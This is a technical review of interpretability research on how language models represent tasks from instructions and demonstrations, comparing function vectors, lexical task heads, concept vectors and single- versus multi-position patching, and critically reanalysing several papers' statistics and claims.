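Adding function vectors derived from instructions to the residual stream a third of the way through the network raised accuracy on the query alone from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the many possible wordings of an instruction to produce a more diffuse representation that a few attention heads could not capture.

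Instruction vectors were much more effective in post-trained models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which was released at four stages of training, they improved after training on example responses and again after training on human preferences, but changed little after the last stage, reinforcement learning. Instruction vectors from post-trained models also raised accuracy substantially in three base models, though not in the Llama 3.2 base models. The three that improved could apparently use an instruction vector better than they could produce one.

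Each vector did worse when the researchers tested it in the other's setting. Instruction vectors' performance fell more, and they performed poorly in prompts with shuffled demonstrations. But Todd and colleagues had shown that a demonstration vector can also induce a task when the prompt contains only the query, so both vectors can produce the same behaviour from the same prompt. The argument that they differ therefore depends mainly on which attention heads produce them.

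### How much overlap chance would produce

The two lists of 20 heads had seven in common in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B and four in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Davidson and colleagues call the sets "mostly distinct", which is fair for overlaps of 35% and 20%. That doesn't mean the sets are unrelated, which would have to be judged by comparing the overlap with that of two lists drawn at random.

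If a model has $N$ heads and someone draws two lists of $k$ heads independently, the expected number in both is $k^2/N$. The probability that exactly $m$ heads appear in both is

$$P(m) = \binom{k}{m}\binom{N-k}{k-m} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k}$$

Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads (28 layers of 24), so two random lists of 20 would share 400 / 672 ≈ 0.6 heads on average. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), so the average would be 400 / 1,024 ≈ 0.4. The observed overlaps of seven and four heads are ten to twelve times as large. Random lists would overlap at least that much about four times in ten million for Llama-3.2-3B and about once in 2,400 for Llama-3.1-8B.

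This comparison exaggerates the evidence for sharing because heads that influence the task are spread unevenly across the layers. A head at the last token can pass on the task only after earlier layers have processed the demonstrations or the instruction, and only early enough for later layers to use the result. Two searches might therefore choose the same layers without choosing the same heads within them. A fairer null draws only from the layers where such heads occur. The table shows how the result changes if the lists come from a band of ten layers or of five.

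| Model and observed overlap | Heads in the draw | Expected overlap | Probability of at least the observed overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 7 shared | all 672 | 0.6 | 0.00004% |
| | 240 (ten layers) | 1.7 | 0.04% |
| | 120 (five layers) | 3.3 | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 shared | all 1,024 | 0.4 | 0.04% |
| | 320 (ten layers) | 1.3 | 2.8% |
| | 160 (five layers) | 2.5 | 22% |

Chance is unlikely to produce seven shared heads, even when both lists come from the same few layers, but it might explain the four shared heads in the larger model.

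Researchers who have the lists needn't guess the width of the band. If layer $\ell$ contains $d_\ell$ heads from the demonstration list and $i_\ell$ from the instruction list, and each layer has $H$ heads, the expected overlap within layers is

$$\sum_\ell \frac{d_\ell\, i_\ell}{H}$$

For example, if both lists had five heads in each of the same four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, chance would produce 4 × 25 / 32 ≈ 3.1 shared heads. If the lists had no layers in common, chance would produce none. In the base models, the heads that appeared only on the instruction list were several layers deeper on average than the demonstration heads, but in the post-trained models the two groups were at almost the same depth. Chance overlap is therefore probably lower in the base models, so the same number of shared heads is stronger evidence of sharing there.

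The cutoff of 20 also leaves out more of the effect under instructions than under demonstrations, because demonstration effects are concentrated in a few strong heads and instruction effects are spread more thinly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top ten demonstration heads had 6.5 times the average effect of the top ten instruction heads, while for the top 100 the ratio was 3.4. The heads left out include any weak ones that the two kinds of prompt share.

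### Swapping heads and activations

A function vector is built from the average outputs of a chosen set of heads, and researchers can choose the heads using one kind of prompt and average their outputs over another. Davidson and colleagues built one such mixed vector from the instruction heads' average outputs under demonstrations, and another from the demonstration heads' average outputs under instructions. If both kinds of prompt used the same mechanism, the two mixed vectors should perform about equally well.

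Both mixed vectors did worse than the unmixed ones, and in most comparisons instruction heads with demonstration outputs lost less accuracy than demonstration heads with instruction outputs. As controls, the researchers built vectors from the heads with the smallest effects and from those with the most negative effects. The first left accuracy at baseline, and the second often lowered it. They concluded that inferring a task from an instruction relies on heads that play a minor part in inferring it from demonstrations, while the demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

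They supported this with the causal indirect effects of each list under each kind of prompt. These are the values for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An effect of 0.01 means that patching one head raises the probability of the right answer by one percentage point on average.

| Heads selected under | Effect under demonstrations | Effect under instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
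| Instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

The researchers compared 0.0037 with 0.0019 and found that the instruction heads did better outside their own setting. But top heads have larger effects under demonstrations in general, so the two columns are on different scales. Measured against the best heads in the same column, the instruction heads reach 25% of the demonstration heads' effect (0.0037 / 0.0147), and the demonstration heads reach 28% of the instruction heads' effect (0.0019 / 0.0067). The order is also reversed in the other three models:

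| Model | Instruction heads under demonstrations | Demonstration heads under instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 16% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25% | 28% |

Davidson and colleagues argue that a difference in scale cannot explain the asymmetry, because the median head has a larger effect under instructions. But the median head raises the probability of the right answer by about 0.00001 or less, so its effect is a poor guide to the scale of the top heads.

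The accuracy results are ambiguous for a similar reason, since the two mixed vectors differ both in their heads and in the prompts used to record the heads' outputs. The vector with instruction heads might give higher accuracy because those heads are more versatile, or because outputs recorded under demonstrations carry a stronger task signal regardless of the heads. The swap shows that each list has some effect under the other kind of prompt. Part of that effect comes from the four or seven heads on both lists, and repeating the calculation without them would show whether the remaining heads contribute anything.

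### Adding both vectors, or one vector twice

If the two function vectors carry different information about the task, adding both should help more than adding either one alone. Davidson and colleagues added both at the same layer, a third of the way through the network, and accuracy was higher than with one vector in every main model except the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. That depth was a poor place to intervene in this model, whose demonstration vector worked best at layer 8 and whose instruction vector worked best at layer 15.

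Adding two vectors also makes the intervention stronger, which might help whatever the second vector contains. Suppose the demonstration vector is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{a}$ and the instruction vector is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ is the part they share. Then

$$\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{i} = 2\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}, \qquad 2\mathbf{d} = 2\mathbf{s} + 2\mathbf{a}$$

Both sums double the shared part. If only $\mathbf{s}$ mattered, they would work equally well, and if a single copy of $\mathbf{s}$ were too weak, both would work better than $\mathbf{d}$ alone.

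The researchers therefore ran a control in which they added the same vector twice. For some models and settings, this worked about as well as adding both the demonstration and instruction vectors, and occasionally better. Adding both had a clearer advantage when they tested each vector in the other's setting, and when they chose the best layer for each model. They conclude that some of the benefit comes from the strength of the intervention, and leave measuring how much to future work. Comparing each vector at its best strength with the best mixture of the two would better show whether combining them helps beyond the added strength. The results from adding both vectors are weak evidence that demonstrations and instructions represent the task differently.

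### Heads whose outputs name the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) instead began with the question of why a model's accuracy depends so much on the wording of a prompt. The researchers looked for heads whose outputs read as the name of the task, which they call lexical task heads. They studied 17 tasks in 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Most of the detailed results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

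For each task, they wrote a list of descriptive terms in advance. The list for capitals consists of variants of "city" and "capital", and the list for antonyms includes "opposite" and "reverse". They then applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last token. A head counts as lexical for a prompt if at least one of its ten highest-ranked tokens is on the task's list. It counts as lexical for a style of prompt, either instructions or demonstrations, if it is lexical for at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

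Using only prompts that the model answered correctly, they found one set of lexical task heads for each prompt style. On average, 73% of a task's heads were in both sets. The same head's output can decode to words for different tasks in different prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the output of head 25 in layer 16 decodes to "cities" when the task is to name a capital and to "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker.

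The patching experiment described earlier is stronger evidence than the shared list of heads, because the same heads could write different things under the two styles. In that experiment, averages from instructions and from demonstrations had similar effects on a bare query. After the researchers scaled up the averages, patching recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so these heads account for most of the behaviour on some tasks and only a small part on others.

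The researchers also traced how the task name leads to an answer. They call the heads that decode to answers retrieval heads. When they strengthened the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the right answer, and each raised that answer's logit further. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the outputs of the lexical task heads grew with the number of demonstrations, as did accuracy.

Some failures appear to come from a competing task. The demonstration "Hwasong-6: North Korea" can pair a product with either its producer or its country. When the intended task was to name the producer, a prompt with this demonstration activated fewer of the heads for that task and activated the "country" heads more strongly. The model then named the country for other products too.

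The base models also have lexical task heads. On most tasks they have fewer than the post-trained versions, but the heads are largely the same ones and have comparable effects. The instruction vectors of Davidson and colleagues, in contrast, depend heavily on post-training.

### Whether a loose rule could inflate the overlap

The test requires only one matching token out of ten, on one prompt in ten, so the 73% figure needs checking against the ways such a lenient rule could produce it.

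Set size alone can't explain the 73% overlap, although larger sets do overlap more by chance. If both sets of heads were random, the second would be expected to contain the same share of the first set as of all the heads. To reach 73% in a model with 1,024 heads, the second set would need about 750 of them. Even if lexical task heads occurred only in a band of ten layers, the second set would need about 230 of the 320 heads there.

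Random matches are also unlikely to explain the overlap. If a head unrelated to the task has a 5% chance of producing a listed word on any prompt, and the researchers test 100 prompts per style, it has about a 2.8% chance of passing the 10% threshold in each style. In a model with 1,024 such heads, about 29 would pass by accident in each style, but fewer than one would pass in both. Accidental matches therefore make the overlap smaller by adding heads that are not shared.

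A greater concern is that a head may write the same words regardless of the task. Some lists contain common words, such as "after", "before" and "last". A head that writes "after" at the end of most prompts would count as lexical for the task of naming the next item under both styles, even though it doesn't represent that task. The researchers found that unrelated tasks often activate different heads, but this does not rule out such a head, because other tasks have different lists. A direct test would count how often each head matches a task's list on prompts for other tasks. Head 25 in layer 16 would do well on this test because its words change with the task.

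The threshold can also hide differences in strength. Suppose ten heads name the task on 80% of prompts in both styles, ten do so on 80% of prompts with demonstrations and 15% of those with instructions, and another ten have the opposite pattern. With a threshold of 10%, all 30 heads count as lexical in both styles, so the overlap is 100%. With a threshold of 50%, each style has 20 heads and the two share ten, so the overlap is 50%. The paper's sensitivity analysis reports how the number of heads changes as the rule becomes stricter, but not how the overlap changes.

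The denominator of the 73% overlap also matters, and the paper does not define it. If one style has 20 heads and the other has 40, and they share 15, the overlap is 75% of the smaller set, 38% of the larger set, and 33% of all the distinct heads. The 73% is therefore hard to compare with the seven out of 20 in Davidson and colleagues' study.

The researchers tested the choice of terms by asking three language models to write their own lists, and found comparable heads. They also report that similar outputs from both styles have similar effects when patched, which the selection rule does not guarantee. The claim of a common mechanism is therefore better supported than the 73% figure, which could be substantially lower under a stricter rule.

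### How both results can hold

The two studies mostly examined different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* compared its lexical task heads with the top 20 function-vector heads, and the two sets were largely disjoint. The studies also chose their heads in different ways:

| | Function-vector study | Lexical study |
|---|---|---|
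| How a head qualifies | It raises the probability of the right answer when patched alone | Its output decodes to a word for the task |
| Selection across tasks | One list for all tasks | A separate list for each task |
| Number kept | 20 | All that pass the rule |
| Main evidence on sharing | Which heads the lists have in common | Common heads, and the effect of patching from either style |

Averaging effects over all tasks lowers the scores of heads that serve only a few of them. A head that worked on just one of the 50 tasks would need to raise the probability of the right answer on that task by about 0.34 (0.0067 × 50) to match the mean score of the top 20 instruction heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A head that specifies French as the target language could therefore rank far below the cutoff.

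Scoring heads one at a time also tends to miss heads that act together. The lexical study instead patched all of a task's heads at once and scaled up their outputs.

A model could therefore have one group of heads that name the task under both styles and another that triggers the task more strongly and differs between styles. The lexical study describes its heads as only a partial mechanism. It notes that demonstrations and instructions also produce different function vectors, and suggests that the earlier stage of detecting the task probably differs, since the model has to infer the task from demonstrations but can read it from an instruction.

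The 2025 claim still holds as long as it stays limited to function vectors, because the lexical study found a common representation of another kind. In their published abstract, Davidson and colleagues also call the two mechanisms "different, partly overlapping", which fits the chance calculation better than "mostly distinct".

The patching results contradict a broader version of this claim in the caption of the paper's first figure: "Different prompting methods yield distinct task representations". Without the restriction to function vectors, the caption implies that the model has no task representation common to both styles, but the results show that it has one for at least some tasks. The paper's warning that monitoring a model's tasks across forms of prompt will be difficult also needs qualification. For tasks with a simple name, both styles activate lexical task heads, which offer a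 signal for monitoring, although it may be weak when these heads recover only 10% of performance.

### Other presentations and modalities

Evidence from other kinds of presentation is also mixed, and the answer again depends on which representation the researchers examined.

Whole task vectors can transfer between text and images. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested models that accept both text and images on six tasks, such as naming the capital of a country shown in a picture. They patched the residual-stream state from a prompt with five text demonstrations into a prompt that contained only an image. In Idefics2, the best of their three models, average accuracy was 51%, compared with 18% when the same text demonstrations came before the image in the prompt. Prompts with image demonstrations reached 43%. Written instructions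 also produced task vectors that worked on images.

The text vector worked on image queries, so the model can use one representation for both text and images. But image demonstrations did not produce the same vector as text demonstrations. The image vectors reached only 31% in Idefics2, and on naming an animal's young they scored 3%, compared with 62% for text vectors. Luo and colleagues suggest that the image vectors are noisier because the model has to recognise what is in each picture before working out the task.

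They also compared each vision-language model with the text-only model it was built from. On the same text demonstrations, the two models' task vectors had cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.89 in the two pairs tested. Mismatched vectors had an average similarity of 0.58, so a high cosine similarity is less informative than it looks. The stronger evidence is that vectors from the text-only models worked on image queries at least as well as the vision-language models' own vectors.

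In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), function vectors from open-ended prompts grouped by concept, such as antonyms or categories, in both languages tested. Vectors from multiple-choice prompts all grouped together, whatever the concept. Researchers might therefore have reported a shared representation if they had varied only the language, or none if they had varied only the question type.

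Nam and colleagues (2025) concluded that instruction following and learning from demonstrations rely on separable mechanisms. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* cites their work as evidence that the two styles differ. Their conclusion is compatible with shared lexical task heads, since separable mechanisms can have parts in common.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* searched for heads whose outputs stay similar when the format changes. For each head, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts. They computed the rank correlation between these similarities and an indicator of whether the two prompts shared a concept. They selected the heads with the highest correlations and summed their outputs to form a concept vector. In Llama 3.1 70B, concept vectors grouped mainly by concept across open-ended and multiple-choice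 prompts, and across English and French, although some trace of the format remained.

The researchers then used both kinds of vector to steer the 70-billion-parameter model towards antonyms in prompts that mixed antonyms with translation into French. The query was "salty", and the model would otherwise have begun the French translation. The figures show the token with the largest gain in probability.

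| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French, open-ended | start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English, multiple-choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Concept vectors thus had much the same effect whatever format they came from, but they did almost nothing when the prompt contained only a query. They could strengthen a task that the prompt had already introduced, whereas function vectors could make the model perform a task that the prompt had not introduced. The representation that is most stable across formats therefore seems to have little ability to make the model perform the task without help from the prompt.

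The highest-ranked heads behind the two kinds of vector were almost entirely different. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two top-20 lists shared one head. The top-100 lists shared 28, while random lists of that length would share about 10 (100 × 100 / 1,024). Both kinds of head also occurred at similar depths, so some of the extra overlap may reflect their similar depth rather than a common function.

They offer two explanations for the separation. The concept heads might detect the task and pass it to the function-vector heads, which then start it, or they might be a backup that matters only when the usual route fails. Ablating the function-vector heads and measuring the concept heads again would help decide between these explanations. The concept heads' effect should grow if they are a backup and shrink if they only supply the function-vector heads.

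## Tasks that one vector does not carry

Most of the comparisons between prompts described so far relied on extracting one compact vector from each prompt, but some tasks may have no such vector. If a model stores a task's rule in eight places, single vectors extracted from two prompts might differ or have no effect, even though the prompts share all eight places. Since 2024, several papers have reported tasks of this kind. Some conclude that one vector is too weak, and others that no task vector exists.

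### String length and the claim of non-existence

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, compared two tasks in LLaMA-7B. In the first, naming capitals, a single demonstration raised accuracy from 0 to 70%. The second had an invented rule, answering 0 for random strings of fewer than six characters and 1 for strings of six or more, as in "wkc->0, fezffgghijk->1, niaps->". One demonstration isn't enough to determine the cutoff, and accuracy passed 80% only with more than seven demonstrations.

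The researchers copied the state at the final arrow into another prompt, as Hendel and colleagues had done. On the capitals task, a vector from three or more demonstrations worked as well as the demonstrations themselves. On the string-length task, accuracy stayed close to chance (50%). The researchers conclude in the abstract that task vectors "do not exist" in tasks whose rule takes several demonstrations to define.

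The paper also reports accuracy on several categorisation tasks of this type:

| Task | Real demonstrations | Task vector, averaged over samples | Task vector from one prompt | States at all answer positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String length, letters a and b only | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| String length, all letters | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Digit is 5 or more | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
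| y ≥ x for a point (x, y), 8 demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| y ≥ x for a point (x, y), 16 demonstrations | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

On the simplest strings, the averaged vector reached an accuracy of 0.61. Zheng and colleagues used 5,000 samples, so the standard error is about 0.007 and the score is about 16 standard errors above guessing. The vector kept 39% of the model's advantage over guessing (0.11 out of 0.28), while the averaged vector for digits kept 86%. These figures support the claim that task vectors are weaker on most of these tasks, but not the claim that they are absent.

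The stronger wording is defensible under a stricter definition of a task vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if its accuracy is close to the accuracy with demonstrations and higher than the accuracy without them. The string-length vector fails this standard because its accuracy of 0.61 is well below the 0.78 reached with demonstrations.

The vector may also have carried no rule. It may only have made the model answer 0 or 1, and the model may tend to pair longer strings with the larger number. A control would use demonstrations of the reversed rule, with 0 for long strings. The vector from these demonstrations should reverse the model's answers if it carries the rule, and leave them unchanged if the model is following its own tendency.

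A vector can also have an effect even when accuracy is near 50%. Zheng and colleagues describe the receiving prompt both as having no demonstrations and as having dummy demonstrations. If it had no demonstrations, the model would have little reason to answer 0 or 1 after a random string and an arrow, so a vector that made it guess between the two would already have conveyed the form of the answer.

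### Local and global task vectors

Zheng and colleagues propose that each demonstration leaves its own "rule vector" at its answer token, and that the model uses all of these vectors to answer the query. To test this, they copied the states at every answer position into a prompt with the same number of demonstrations but random answers. On simple strings, accuracy rose to 0.66, recovering 57% of the advantage over guessing.

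According to the text, this method beat the task vector on all the categorisation tasks, but on digits the averaged task vector scored 0.62 and the answer positions 0.60. The comparison may also favour the answer positions, because even random answers show the model that it should reply with 0 or 1. If the task vector went into a prompt without demonstrations, part of the gap between 0.61 and 0.66 could come from the difference in prompts.

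Ablation gives a fairer comparison because both tasks undergo the same intervention. The researchers set the states at the answer positions to zero, a few at a time. Accuracy on capitals held up until they had zeroed all of the states, whereas accuracy on string length fell gradually. The gradual fall fits a task in which each demonstration contributes some evidence about the boundary.

The states at the answer positions also seem to contain more than a copy of the demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues removed the directions that encode the length of each string. This greatly lowered accuracy in early layers but made little difference in the middle layers, where copying the states works best. By the middle layers, the model had apparently already turned the lengths into something closer to a rule. This evidence is weaker if the states also encode length outside those directions, because the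 removal would miss it.

In December 2025, the researchers revised the 2024 paper and retitled it *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. A local task vector is the state at one demonstration's answer, and a global task vector is one state that represents the task for the whole prompt, such as the state at the final arrow. The new title fits the data better than the original claim that task vectors do not exist, because it identifies where the task information is. The researchers had already suggested in the original paper that naming capitals uses both kinds, with local vectors merging into a global one in later layers. For string length, they saw no such merging and found no global task vector in LLaMA-7B that came close to the performance of the demonstrations.

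### One position and many positions

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, patching one position never transferred a task, which appears to be much stronger evidence of absence. The main experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and eight tasks, such as writing a word in capitals, repeating it or giving its antonym. For each pair of tasks, *Single-Position Intervention Fails* averaged the state at one position over ten prompts for the source task, and copied the average to the same position in a prompt with five demonstrations of the other task. A transfer succeeded if the model then gave the right answer for the source task.

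At the last token of the demonstrations, no transfer succeeded at any of the 28 layers, although a classifier could identify the task there with 100% accuracy. Transfer also failed at every layer at the first token of the query, where a classifier reached up to 83% accuracy. Each pair of tasks had only ten test inputs, so zero successes for one pair is consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%, but zero successes at every layer make a rate that high unlikely.

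The paper interprets this null result as a demonstration that the model's encoding of the task is "fundamentally distributed". The result doesn't support this by itself, because it would also occur if the model encoded the task at one position that the researchers did not test. They did not test the token just before the answer, where Hendel and colleagues had found their task vectors. The result would also occur if the averaged state poorly approximated the state the model produces on any particular prompt.

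Patching several positions at once provides evidence for a distributed encoding. In a prompt for repeating words, the researchers replaced the layer 8 states at the demonstrations' answer tokens with states from prompts for writing words in capitals. The model switched to capitals in 94% of 50 cases. Replacing all the demonstration tokens gave 96% (95% interval 87% to 99%), and replacing only the input tokens gave 0%. Replacing one to three positions gave 0%, ten gave 10%, and all of them gave about 90%, so the answer positions together can transfer this task when a few of them cannot.

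The 96% is for a single pair of tasks. Across all 56 ordered pairs, patching the answer positions succeeded 16.7% of the time on average, and for 40 of the pairs less than 10% of the time, so the search over many positions also failed for most pairs. This may be because averaging over ten prompts blurs the differences between them, or because answers of different lengths do not line up. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* attributes the failures to incompatible output formats. Capitals did not transfer even to a task identical except for a full stop after the word. If that is right, the states encode a template for the answer rather than an abstract task.

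In the paper's table of controls, shuffling the positions gave 55% on the pair where the unshuffled states gave 95%, although the text reports 0% for all the controls. More than half of the effect therefore remained when the states went to the wrong positions. This would make sense if the answer positions hold similar content, as local task vectors for the same task might.

The paper also calls the query necessary, because adding noise to its first token lowered accuracy by 53% to 100% in the first half of the network. But that token is part of the word the model has to capitalise or repeat, so damaging it would cause errors no matter where the model stored the task. Noise at the last demonstration token did no damage at any layer, as one would expect if the other demonstrations can make up for it, much as backup heads do.

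### Why the 2023 experiments succeeted

Hendel and colleagues transferred tasks with a single state, but they took that state from a different place and inserted it into a different kind of prompt than this study did, so the 0% result may not contradict theirs.

| | Hendel and colleagues, main test | Hendel and colleagues, conflicting tasks | *Single-Position Intervention Fails* |
|---|---|---|---|
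| Position of the copied state | Final arrow, just before the answer | Final arrow, just before the answer | Last demonstration token or first query token |
| Receiving prompt | A query alone | Demonstrations of another task | Five demonstrations of another task |
| Result | About 80–90% of the accuracy with demonstrations | Injected task performed in 77–95% of cases | 0% |

The demonstrations in the receiving prompt are a likely cause, because later layers can attend to them and override the injected state. A bare query has no demonstrations to compete with that state, and most later work has kept this easier design. For example, *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) averaged states from 100 prompts with 60 demonstrations each and patched the average into a single query, at the equals sign before the answer.

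But competing demonstrations can't be the whole explanation, since Hendel and colleagues' vectors usually overrode them in the conflict test. The patched position is the more likely cause. By the middle layers, the state at the final arrow already contains information from the demonstrations. The last token of the demonstrations affects the answer only if later tokens attend to it, and they can attend to the other four demonstrations as well. The models and tasks also differed. Patching the token before the answer in the 3-billion-parameter model would test whether position is the cause.

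### Representations that form just before the answer

Li and colleagues found that a classifier can identify the task at every formatting token, but usually only the state at the colon before the answer transfers the task. This also suggests that position matters. They call the transferable representations "just-in-time" because the model forms them where it needs them instead of maintaining them throughout the prompt. This account predicts little transfer at the two positions in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*.

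The state at the colon does accumulate evidence. In Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, vectors taken after more demonstrations restored more accuracy on 12 of 14 simple tasks, roughly in proportion to the model's accuracy with the demonstrations themselves. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three. The models got much better at both with more demonstrations, but even after 32, the vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy. Vectors for these two tasks also transferred poorly in three Qwen3 models.

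Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have to track a running count and never condense it into one state, or may condense it in a form that the injected vector cannot reactivate. Overwriting the state at the colon could also erase information that the model gathered there in earlier layers. Function vectors do not overwrite the state, but transfer remained difficult with them too.

They also tested prompts that combine several tasks, such as giving the antonym of one word and then doing something else with the next. The vector at the colon covered only the first task. Representations of later tasks formed at the commas, just before the model needed them, but patching the commas alone did not restore the whole sequence. Since a vector may cover only the next step, a researcher who compared two such prompts at the colon could find a shared representation for the first step and miss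 differences in later steps, or find a difference in the first step and miss representations shared in later ones.

### A study of 3,096 tasks

Most of these experiments used no more than a few dozen simple tasks. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) built a collection of 3,096 tasks, each with 30 examples. They started from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions, and had language models write the examples. The tasks include classifying topics, rewriting sentences and translating documents. Because many have no single right answer, a language model gave each response two scores from 0 to 10, one for format and one for correctness.

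The experiments ran on Llama-3-8B with seven demonstrations per prompt. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, vectors from layer 15 gave the best average results, and the researchers used that layer for everything else. The vectors often worked for translating into French, sorting topics into four given categories and turning sentences into commands, but they often failed on other tasks. When asked to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type, the model labelled each item if given demonstrations but repeated the list if given the vector. Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores, which suggests that a vector may convey the kind of answer required without enabling the model to work it out.

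Tikhonov and colleagues considered two possible reasons for the failures. A vector might contain all the necessary information but obscure it with noise, or some of the information might be elsewhere. They tested these explanations on another task, extracting a car's colour, city and model from a description and writing them in JSON, a structured text format. The table shows the average probability that the language model gave to the correct next token over 100 cases.

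| Token to predict | No vector | One vector at the arrow | State from the matching token of a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The label "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The label "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector at the arrow had almost no effect, while states taken from inside the last demonstration's answer had a large one. The rows for the labels are weak evidence of a task representation because the labels are the same in every example, so a state that precedes "color" in a demonstration may only carry the word "color". The rows for the values are more informative. The state before "green" in the demonstration led the model to write "red" for a red car, so it represented the task of giving the colour rather than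 the word "green".

This is good evidence that the JSON task uses several vectors, one for each part of the answer. But the conclusion that complex tasks in general do so rests only on this artificial task. Any of the 3,096 others might fail for another reason, such as having a best layer other than 15. One could test the failed tasks by patching states from inside the demonstrations' answers, as in the JSON experiment, and checking whether performance recovers.

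### A task vector as a single demonstration

The experiments don't show whether a single vector fails because researchers extracted it badly or because it cannot represent the task. A proof that limits what one vector can represent could settle this for a given class of models. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an injected task vector acts like one demonstration that is a weighted mixture of the originals. In the 2026 conference version, Dong and colleagues name this conjecture "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations".

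Their model learns linear mappings from examples. Each input $x_i$ is a vector, each output is $y_i = W x_i$ for an unknown matrix $W$, and the network has to infer $W$ from the prompt. A single attention layer can do this by adding up one term for each demonstration. If a task vector replaces the demonstrations with one mixture, with weights $\beta_i$, there is only one term:

$$\hat W_{\text{prompt}} \propto \sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat W_{\text{vector}} \propto \Big(\sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big)^{\top}$$

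The estimate on the right has rank one, meaning that it sends every input to a multiple of the same vector.

Such an estimate cannot swap two things. Suppose that the task is to change the case of a letter, with "a" as (1, 0) and "A" as (0, 1), and that the prompt demonstrates both directions. The full estimate is the matrix that exchanges the two coordinates:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

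With weights of ½, the mixed demonstration's input and output are both (½, ½). The resulting estimate sends both letters to (¼, ¼), which is equally close to "a" and "A".

No other choice of weights helps. Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix $W$ can send $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Every output of $W$ is a multiple of the same vector, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1.

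They tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations, using tasks that combine a mapping with its inverse.

| Task | Demonstrations, one direction | Task vector, one direction | Demonstrations, both directions | Task vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| English to Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

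In the letter task, the vector usually produced the right letter but did not reliably get its case right, as the theory predicts. The two exceptions were copying letters (0.98 with the vector) and antonyms (0.73, compared with 0.83 with demonstrations). Dong and colleagues match these to $y = x$ and $y = -x$.

Taken literally, the rank-one limit predicts far more failures than occurred in the experiments. A rank-one map sends all 26 letters to multiples of one vector, so it couldn't copy or capitalise them, yet the task vector did both almost perfectly. The pretrained model can probably already capitalise, so the vector only has to select that operation. This agrees with Todd and colleagues' view that a vector triggers a computation. The rank-one argument may therefore not explain the failures on two-way tasks, though those failures are real.

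Another explanation is that the vector holds only the operation its own prompt needs next. Hendel and colleagues' procedure extracts the vector after a dummy query. If the dummy query is "D", the model must produce "d", and the state at the arrow may represent "write in lower case" rather than "change the case". That vector would fail on about half of the real queries, which is close to the observed 0.55. Sorting the results by whether the dummy and real queries need the same case conversion would distinguish the two explanations.

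As a remedy, Dong and colleagues also tried putting a different task vector at every arrow of a prompt that still contained demonstrations. On the two-way tasks in Llama-13B, with four demonstrations, accuracy was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with several. The standard deviations over five trials were 0.9 to 1.5 points, so the gain from the extra vectors was modest. With one demonstration, the gain was even smaller, from 60.4% to 61.8%.

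The proofs assume linear attention, which omits the step that turns scores into weights summing to one. They also assume random linear tasks, a restricted form for the network's weights, and tokens that can attend to both earlier and later positions. They show that solutions of the conjectured form exist where the training gradient can come arbitrarily close to zero, but not that training reaches them. In this model, task vectors improve predictions only if the researchers randomly drop tokens during training, so that the vectors serve as backup copies of the demonstrations.

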